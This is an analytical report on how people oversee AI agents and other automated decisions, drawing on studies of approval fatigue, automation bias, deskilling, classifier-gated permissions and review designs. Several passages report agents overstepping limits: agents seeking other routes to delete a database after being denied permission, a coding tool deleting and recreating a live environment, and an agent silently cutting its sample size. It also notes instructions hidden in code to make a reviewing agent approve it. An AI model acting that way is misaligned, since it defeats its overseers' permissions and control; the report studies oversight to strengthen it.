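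The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the usual problem in overseeing AI is quantity, because people could eventually judge any one action but don't have time to judge them all. He considers this situation more central than the one often discussed, in which a very powerful system takes actions with subtle properties that people cannot understand.

Suppose a project has 1,000 hours of reviewers' time for 100,000 actions, or 36 seconds for each. If one dangerous action takes 50 hours to understand, the reviewers have ample time to investigate it, but only if they know which action to pick. Shlegeris expects the first AI systems with transformative effects to be not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that people would miss a dangerous action by such a system if they spent the project's whole budget on it, but very plausible that they would miss it in the time normally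 available for one action. Research on oversight should therefore aim to reduce the resources needed for a check of a given quality.

Shlegeris accepts that the distinction disappears for actions so subtle that checking one would exceed the entire budget. Bowkis and colleagues worry about cases like this, where people might be unable to evaluate an argument even with unlimited time. In the review condition, d can come close to 1 in Shlegeris's usual case if c is allowed to grow, but in the harder case d stays low however large c gets.

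An experiment could test whether reviewers miss errors because they have too little time or for some other reason. Researchers would give reviewers work containing errors that the researchers had confirmed independently, and vary the time allowed. If reviewers caught 40% of the errors in one hour, 70% in four and 95% in sixteen, the main problem would be lack of time. If they caught 40%, 45% and 46%, more time would not solve it. The researchers would also have to vary the reviewers' expertise and access to evidence, because a lack of either could produce the same plateau.

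For ordinary technical work, the evidence so far fits Shlegeris's description. The security firms in Project Glasswing reach verdicts on the flaws they examine, but there are too few people to examine the rest. The annotators who audited the research runs eventually agreed on every item, although two people can agree on a wrong answer. In both tasks, a person can check directly, by reproducing a flaw or comparing a claim with its source. These cases provide little evidence about a safety argument whose conclusion nobody can test in advance.

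## How well people review: attention and skill

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss an error. In the roof claim, one photograph seemed to show old moss under the slipped tiles. A reviewer might open that photograph and still approve the payment. They may be barely looking because it is their fortieth claim of the day. They may see the moss but assume the agent was right to judge the roof sound. Or they may not know what the moss means, because they have assessed few roofs since the agent took over the routine claims.

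The remedies differ, since a rest will not teach anyone about roofs. Researchers can tell the causes apart by making different comparisons.

| Cause of the missed error | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Attention fades | The same people catch fewer errors late in a session than early in it |
| The reviewer leans towards the machine's answer | People correct an error less often when they think a machine made it than when they think a colleague did |
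| The reviewer lacks practice | People who have relied on AI do worse without it than they used to, or worse than people who never had it |

In 1983, Bainbridge described how attention and skill fade in control rooms. Recent experiments have measured all three causes in people who work with AI.

### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026 Anthropic made Claude Code's auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier replaces the user in approving riskier actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the change with a study of how well people reviewed such actions.

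A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

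Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many similar requests, could explain this decline. But a tester who has approved 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A break might restore a tired person's attention without changing that expectation. Hasty people may also get through more requests, so the commands that appeared late in a session may have gone to less careful testers. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the command would appear.

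Fatigue explains only part of the poor result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have read the commands, and others may have missed the danger or trusted the agent. The study cannot separate these explanations, because no tester saw the same command from a human colleague.

### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

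| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier caught (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their successes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed were therefore also harder for people to catch. Similarly, the human committees studied by Shi and colleagues did worse on the items the AI model got wrong.

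If every command had to get past both the classifier and a person, 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier stops alone. If each tester spent 5 seconds on each of 50 requests, the 1,053 sessions would take 73 hours to review, or about 12 hours for each extra dangerous command stopped. Real sessions rarely contain such a command, so the actual reviewing time for each one stopped would be much higher.

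Because six is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%, though even 11% is below the testers' overall rate of 13.6%. The uncertainty is greater if the 116 commands were mostly variations on a few types, and Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used.

The classifier had also missed the 116 commands and let them through instead of escalating them, so in auto mode nobody would have seen them. The 5% therefore estimates what people would add by checking everything the classifier allows, not how well they decide the cases it leaves undecided.

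After repeated blocks in auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. This is the same user whose judgement the classifier replaced, and the requests now come from an agent that has repeatedly attempted actions the classifier flagged as dangerous. Without any warning, testers approved 85% of the dangerous commands that the classifier would have blocked. The study did not test approvals after a series of blocks, but users may do better then because the interruption is unusual and signals that something is wrong. They have also approved few requests in that session, so they should be less tired.

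### When approving nearly everything is reasonable

Claude Code's users approve 97% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex, although it accepts that most requests are probably safe. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, which is more than these users do. They reject 30 in 1,000, so at least 29 of those rejections would have some reason other than danger.

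The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, which suggests that they don't approve everything out of habit. A plan arrives less often than a permission request and determines much more of the work, so it may deserve more thought. But users can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. Nobody planted a dangerous step in the plans, so the 39% does not show that people are better at finding danger in a plan than in a single command.

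Careful reading can also cost more than it saves. Suppose 1 command in 10,000 would cause $500 of damage. The expected loss is 5 cents per command, while 10 seconds of a developer's time at $45 an hour costs 12.5 cents. Approving without reading is then sensible, even though the developer will eventually approve something harmful. If the damage were $50,000, the expected loss would be $5 and reading would be well worth the time. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones real customers use.

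The testers had even less reason to read carefully, because the code was not theirs and a bad command in a test environment would not have harmed them. Developers protecting their own files might block far more than 13.6%. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how developers behave at work. The comparison between early and late requests is more reliable in this respect, since the testers had no more at stake at the start of a session than at the end.

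Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product, so it had an interest in a low figure for people and a high one for the classifier. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which may have suited a classifier built to block irreversible and destructive actions. In Anthropic's earlier test on real cases of overreach, the classifier missed 17%. In a later test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These results make it plausible that the classifier catches most dangerous actions, but neither test measured people.

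Data from real use support the same conclusion, though they also have weaknesses. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

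By June 2026 nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had already written a rule that let some commands run without asking permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Without the classifier, therefore, commands would often have run with no review.

### The same wrong mark under two labels

Researchers testing whether people favour a machine's answer have to keep the answer the same and change only its supposed source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. The teacher then gave their own mark.

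The suggested mark was always wrong by three points. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four of the student's five answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teachers had a checklist of which answers were right, so they needed no special skill to work out the fair mark. Each had only one piece of work, so they had no time to become tired.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "human" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
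|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark by an average of 1.39 points when they thought it came from AI and 1.59 points otherwise, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and region, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. For the lenient mark, the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance.

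A wrong mark already on the page swayed teachers more than the label saying who had given it. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark, which they could read off a checklist. Labelling the harsh mark as the AI's added 0.2 to 0.3 points. An insurer that replaced its AI recommendations with a colleague's would therefore still see most of this effect.

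Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference mainly to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. The evidence for this is weaker, partly because teachers rated the AI after marking the work, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. The explanation also fits badly with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions.

The teachers' only incentive was a 50-cent donation to charity, and no student received the marks. If the result carries over to insurance, it matters most for a claims office's harsh decisions, which are refusals and underpayments. A reviewer might raise a low offer less if it came from an AI agent than if it came from a colleague, and the customer would then receive less money.

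People sometimes give AI predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists did this, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated their own findings and the AI's as independent, although both may be based on the same shadow on an X-ray.

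*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions, partly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore be sceptical of an agent and still check its confident recommendations less thoroughly. What Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, in which people do not look at the available evidence, may arise in this way without much trust in the machine.

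### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that began using an AI detection system in late 2021. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

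The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI or not, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. For example, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes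 that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

Another figure in the paper adds to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it. If dependence on AI had been the only change, giving doctors the AI should have restored their earlier performance or improved on it. The lower rate is easier to explain if the patients or the working conditions had changed too, although the difference could also be due to chance.

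Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests that their habits changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people become less motivated and less focused. That would be a failure of attention, which a doctor might correct within a day, while regaining a lost skill would take practice.

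*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such decline. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
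|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the result is consistent with a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%, so it does not rule out a moderate loss.

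Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, with no comparison group. The less experienced doctors began the last phase well over a year after the first and might have been expected to improve in that time, so an unchanged result could mean that they missed some learning. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In Poland, unlike in Norway, doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without it, and a doctor who expects the AI to be back tomorrow may behave differently from one who has stopped using it.

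The Polish result has little other support in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only that study. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring. Experienced reviewers may well lose skill when AI takes over their routine work, but these studies, which lasted only months or a few years, do not establish that.

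### Learning to code with an assistant

People who are still learning have less skill to lose, but they may never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in research for Anthropic with 52 software developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and the others had only web search and the instructions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

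The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. However, everyone in that group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

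The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned this skill by making mistakes. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is less reliable than the overall result.

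Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who only had it write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven people who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as the average without AI. Two others, who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so more capable or more curious developers may have asked better questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway.

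The trial measured what people remembered immediately after about half an hour's work, whereas learning a skill takes months. Participants received a flat fee and instructions to work fast, and they would never need Trio again. Developers who had to maintain the code might try harder to understand it. Shen and Tamkin also used GPT-4o in a chat window. They expect agents that do more of the work alone to leave people with even less understanding, but they did not test one. The blogger smbadiwe asks whether knowing the details of a library will matter once AI handles them. That objection is stronger for people who only write code than for reviewers, who need some of those details to recognise a mistake.

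Larger experiments have found similar short-term effects on other tasks. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but after it was removed they did worse than people who had worked without it and were more likely to give up. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse after its removal, and they asked more often when help cost them less. But they chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may be that people who found the puzzles hard were more likely to ask.

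A greater tendency to give up would especially hinder reviewers, because the cases left to them have no quick answer. Trainees also have fewer chances to practise. Many experienced claims reviewers learned on simple claims, where a senior colleague could easily correct them. Where software pays those claims, a trainee's first cases may be the ones it could not settle.

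## How to design human review

A company that wants its reviewers to catch more errors has to know why they miss them. More experienced reviewers help if the problem is skill, but not if nobody has time to open the file. Each of the main designs for human review addresses only some of these problems.

### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times report, describes a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's technology. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

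Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC reporting that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, so it is unclear whether the sign-off rule ever applied. Amazon does confirm a narrower check in its cloud business, AWS, which made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after an earlier incident.

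The company also disputes the cause of the outages. The Financial Times reported that an early version of a document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. A senior engineer might have recognised the advice as outdated, but only if they could see its source.

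Senior reviewers have skill and authority, but they also need information and time to review well. Suppose eight engineers each submit five AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. One senior engineer would need ten hours a day to check them all. Experts do catch some errors, as did a researcher Suh and colleagues interviewed, but Amazon has given no figures on whether senior sign-off prevents outages.

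### Machines approve and people set the rules

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, doubts that people can reliably approve agents' actions. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing…*, Brandwine compares reviewers to nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones. Brandwine says people who approve one action after another start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* (2026) reports that two internal problems persuaded Amazon to prefer automated permission policies. Anthropic's test of permission requests fits Brandwine's view, since testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

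Amazon restricts agents with several layers of rules. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software generates narrower permissions for each task. Each agent also has its own identity, so the log records which agent acted and on whose behalf. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible.

Rules apply as strictly to an agent's five-hundredth action as to its first, but the agent may look for a way around them. Brandwine describes agents that are asked to upgrade a database and fixate on deleting and recreating it. When told they lack permission, they look for another way to get the same result. Amazon had more success when it explained that the deletion would disrupt a live service, although Brandwine gives no figures.

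Holding the deployer responsible is fairer than blaming someone who had five seconds to approve a command, because the deployer chooses what the agent may do. But an agent can cause harm in a way its deployer had no reason to expect, and a permission rule can't determine what a user meant by "clean up old branches".

### Monperrus's case against human code review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that software teams should stop requiring people to review routine code changes and have other AI agents check them instead. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and code that a named person must legally answer for.

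In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus starts from the claim that agents can achieve every goal of code review at lower cost. He points out that agents solve more than 80% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and that AI review comments have compared well with human ones in some tests. But SWE-bench gives agents a description of each problem, while a reviewer also has to notice problems nobody has reported. A longer version of the paper leaves a direct comparison of agents and people to future research, and accepts that claims about which is better "rest on proxy evidence" until then.

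Code review also spreads knowledge within a team. Agents can write explanations on demand, but in Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers who had an AI assistant learned less. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace them.

Monperrus also claims that human review of AI-written code provides no real assurance, because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests. The source is a 2015 paper about Microsoft, which predates coding agents. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a more encouraging result from 1976. Fagan, who developed formal code inspections at IBM, reported that in some cases they found up to 80% of errors before testing. Those inspections used trained moderators and written checklists, and people had written the code. They show that human review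 can work when a company invests in it, but few companies could afford such inspections for everything their agents produce.

The last claim is that the extra defects people catch are no longer worth the time. Suppose 2% of changes contain a defect, an agent catches 80% of the defects, and a person would catch 15% of the rest. If each defect costs $5,000, human review saves an average of $3 per change, far less than the review itself costs if each check is $15. If a defect in a payment system costs $500,000, the same review saves an average of $300 per change. Monperrus is probably right about many routine changes, provided the team can tell beforehand which ones are routine.

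An AI reviewer can also miss defects, so Monperrus proposes using several that must all agree. If two agents each miss 20 of 100 defects, about 4 will escape both if their misses are unrelated, but more will escape if the agents tend to miss the same ones. Shi and colleagues found that different models' errors tend to overlap, so a second agent may add less than its own accuracy suggests. Monperrus recommends specialised security models to reduce this risk.

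A more serious problem is that attackers can hide instructions in a program that tell the reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence exists. Anthropic protects its classifier by removing the contents of files, but this wouldn't work for an agent that reviews code, because it has to read the code.

### Plans and specifications

Monperrus expects developers to become "specifiers", who state what they want precisely enough for agents to build it. Kamalı and colleagues want to keep people at the main decision points. They also want each change to include the reasons for it from the start, because reviewers often do not know why someone made it. They cite evidence that reviewers with AI help raise more minor issues but find no more serious defects.

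Someone who approves a plan takes part in the reasoning before the agent acts, so they have less to reconstruct afterwards. Claude Code's users also seem to consider plans before approving them, since they reject 39% of them.

An agent can carry out an approved plan incorrectly. One agent described to Suh and colleagues used 20 samples instead of 2,000. A specification can prevent this if it states the minimum number and software checks it, but somebody has to think of the requirement first.

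A mistake in a specification also affects every case the specification covers. Suppose reviewers decide 500 claims for spoiled food individually and get 50 wrong for various reasons. A written definition of "reasonable care" might reduce the errors to 20, but all 20 could involve customers who opened the freezer to move their food to a neighbour's. The rule would treat these customers worse than individual review did. But an insurer that discovers the flaw can find and correct all 20 errors together.

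### Asking for one missing fact

A deferral rule passes a whole decision to a person, even if the system lacks only one fact. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show how much accuracy this can lose. The example is abstract, but a damaged laptop can illustrate the same point equally well.

The insurer's system records whether the policy has an excess, the part of a loss that the customer pays. A person who calls the repair shop learns whether the laptop needs a £300 repair or a £1,000 replacement. All four combinations are equally common.

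| | Repair | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No excess | Pay £300 | Pay £1,000 |
| £100 excess | Pay £200 | Pay £900 |

The system has the row but must guess the column, while the person knows the column but must guess the row, so each is right half the time. The deferral rule uses only the excess, which doesn't indicate who has guessed correctly, so no such rule can do better than 50%. If the person tells the system what the shop said, the system is right every time.

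A real reviewer could probably look up the excess. The example fits better when the machine uses information a reviewer cannot easily take in, such as a complex pattern in a patient's vital signs, and the reviewer has talked to the patient.

People have limited time to answer questions, so Pugnana and colleagues also work out when to ask. For each case, the system estimates how much a person's answer would reduce its expected error. If staff can answer questions about 100 of 1,000 claims, the system chooses the 100 with the largest expected reduction. It may skip a very uncertain claim if the answer would leave the claim just as uncertain.

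The researchers tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three doctors. Asking worked no better than deferring when the system received a simulated doctor's verdict on whether the patient was healthy. When it instead received the share of doctors who had seen each of four abnormalities, accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral.

That comparison favours asking, because the shares combine several doctors' readings while the deferral system used a single verdict. The asking system outperformed both the doctor and the machine only when it could ask about at least 95% of the images, so it would save doctors very little work.

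The method always requests the same kind of information, but a system like SPEC, which lists the facts missing from a benefits case, could help choose the question. Neither method ensures that the answer is true, which matters when the insurer suspects fraud. If a person supplies one fact and the machine then makes the final decision, the law may still treat the decision as solely automated.

### Evidence without a verdict

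In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mainly at Google DeepMind, routed cases by the AI's confidence and helped the people who received the uncertain ones. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

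The system kept the AI's verdict when confidence was above 0.62 and sent the other 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of those 280, while the majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
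| AI, with people who saw its evidence on the uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

Routing worked better here than for Shi and colleagues. Jain and colleagues attribute their gain to a fairly reliable confidence score and to the fact that people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the difficult sentences. They chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

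The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. Only showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

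People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences it judged correctly. But they did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences it judged wrongly, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The benefit of evidence did not last. In a later round, people from the same pool scored 82.7% without help on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped significantly on the uncertain sentences, and showing people the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. The experiment that produced the 91.3% result was open to earlier participants, so practice may also explain some of that gain.

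Rating 280 sentences takes just over 100 hours of human time, at about 5.5 ratings per sentence and 15 ratings an hour. People with evidence got about 67 more of the sentences right than the AI did, so each extra correct answer took about an hour and a half.

### An assistant for court staff

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the Superior Court of Los Angeles, found that an AI's verdict can help when it comes with quotations that reviewers can check. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond, so usually nobody points out errors in the creditor's documents. Court attorneys have an average of four minutes for each case, and the files in the study averaged about 55 pages.

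The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether to find each legal requirement met and links its explanation to quotations from the case file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Each student had up to ten minutes per case.

With the assistant, average accuracy on a requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. The time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%. Gains were largest where students had to search many pages. For example, they made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt.

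The evidence on serious errors is thinner. In 11 reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright, students rejected 73% without the assistant and 82% with it, a difference of one review. In 18 reviews of cases where the creditor had asked for too much, students did much better with the assistant, catching the error in 94% instead of 61%.

Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by counting cases where a student followed the assistant's wrong recommendation on a point an unaided student got right. This happened in a few cases for each requirement, but students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes. Students found 12 of 19 defects in debtors' addresses with the assistant and 13 without it. On whether the requested amount matched the original complaint, the assistant alone was right 93% of the time and students using it were right 91% of the time. These differences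 are too small to be reliable.

The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, whereas the AI in the DeepMind study was right on only 60.5% of the sentences it passed to people. Following a verdict is more likely to help when the verdict is usually right. Jain and colleagues saw signs of this pattern. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some other kinds of help did better than evidence alone. A sensible policy would therefore show reviewers cited verdicts on cases the AI handles well, but only evidence on cases it escalates because it is unsure.

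Court staff might benefit more or less than the students did. They have more experience but less time, and they do not usually work from the explicit checklist that both groups of students received. The quotations come from the creditor's own filings, so a reviewer can use them to confirm that a document gives a certain date or amount, but not that the document is true.

### Audits, planted errors and practice

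Better help for reviewers doesn't catch errors the machine never escalates, but a random audit can find some of them. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had already granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. People had made these decisions, but the same method works for a machine's decisions. Three research assistants each spent an average of 14 minutes per case, so the audit took about 130 hours.

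An insurer could have its staff decide 300 routine claims without seeing the machine's answers. At 2 minutes each, this would take 10 hours. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the machine was wrong on 1% of easy claims and staff on 3%. If their errors did not overlap, they would disagree on about 12 of the 300, and the staff would be wrong on 9 of those. The insurer would therefore need to check each disagreement carefully before blaming the machine, which would add 4 hours at 20 minutes each.

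This audit would find only about 3 of the machine's 90 errors. It could also miss a weakness in a type of claim that makes up 1 in 100 claims, since it would include only about three of that type. Sampling more heavily from types that are new or attractive to fraudsters would help, but would take more hours.

Deciding claims without the machine's answer also gives reviewers practice. Participants in the DeepMind study became more accurate between rounds, although some of the improvement may be due to who chose to return. Nobody has established how many routine cases a reviewer needs to stay skilled, and the colonoscopy studies do not settle whether experienced people lose much skill.

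An audit measures how often the machine is wrong, but not how often reviewers catch its errors. The insurer can measure their catch rate by planting claims whose right answers it knows. Monperrus proposes measuring the share of planted or independently confirmed defects that an AI reviewer catches, and the share that reach users despite its approval. Both measures work as well for human reviewers. If the insurer's staff catch 24 of 30 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 80%, and the true rate is plausibly between about 63% and 90%.

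Planted errors can mislead the insurer about how well staff catch real ones if they are more obvious than real errors, or so alike that staff learn to recognise them. The insurer also has to make sure, as Anthropic did in its permission study, that approving a planted error does no harm.

### Actions that people can undo

Some errors will get through any review, so a company can also limit the damage they do. GeekWire summarises a Financial Times report on a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the event did not have a big impact and that misconfigured access controls can cause trouble with any developer tool.

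fwd:cloudsec's *Artificial Intelligence 🤝 Natural Stupidity* (2026), a conference talk, makes the case that deleting a live system is not necessarily bad. People could always write scripts that did damage faster than anyone could click. The argument is convincing if engineers can rebuild the system within minutes from saved copies, but less so if rebuilding takes 13 hours.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, also favours limits set in advance. *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026) reports his view that AI safety cannot rely on an "emergency brake". *AWS* (Skai.gr, 2026) reports that he wants stricter controls, limits on access and continuous monitoring of agents.

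Reversible actions work best alongside audits, because reversibility reduces the loss from an error only if somebody notices the error in time. Suppose an insurer makes wrong payments of £1,000 each and can recover 80% of any it discovers. Its average loss per wrong payment is £800 if it discovers a quarter of them, and £280 if it discovers nine in ten.

Some harm is permanent, as when an agent sends private data to a stranger and cannot take it back. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for repairs to a family's home, the family may eventually get the money, but only after living with the damage for months.

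### A redesigned claims line

The insurer in the earlier example receives 9,000 easy claims and 1,000 hard ones. Its staff spend 20 minutes on each hard claim, or 333 hours in total, whatever makes it hard. Suppose that 600 of the hard claims lack a fact, 250 turn on a vague rule or conflicting aims, and 150 show signs of deception. Suppose also that the machine proposes to refuse 180 of the easy claims. The insurer could then divide the work like this:

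| Work | Claims | Human time for each | Total hours | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine payments | 8,820 | None | 0 | The machine pays, but holds large payments for a day |
| Routine refusals | 180 | 10 minutes | 30 | A reviewer checks the cited evidence and decides |
| Missing facts | 600 | 8 minutes | 80 | A claims handler obtains the fact and decides |
| Vague rules and conflicting aims | 250 | 30 minutes | 125 | A senior reviewer decides and records the reasons |
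| Signs of deception | 150 | 60 minutes | 150 | An investigator checks sources the customer does not control |
| Random investigations | 30 of the claims with missing facts | 60 minutes | 30 | An investigator checks them as if they were suspicious |
| Random audit | 300 of the routine payments | About 3 minutes | 14 | Staff decide without seeing the machine's answer |
| Planted errors | 30 | 20 minutes | 10 | Staff review them among real claims |

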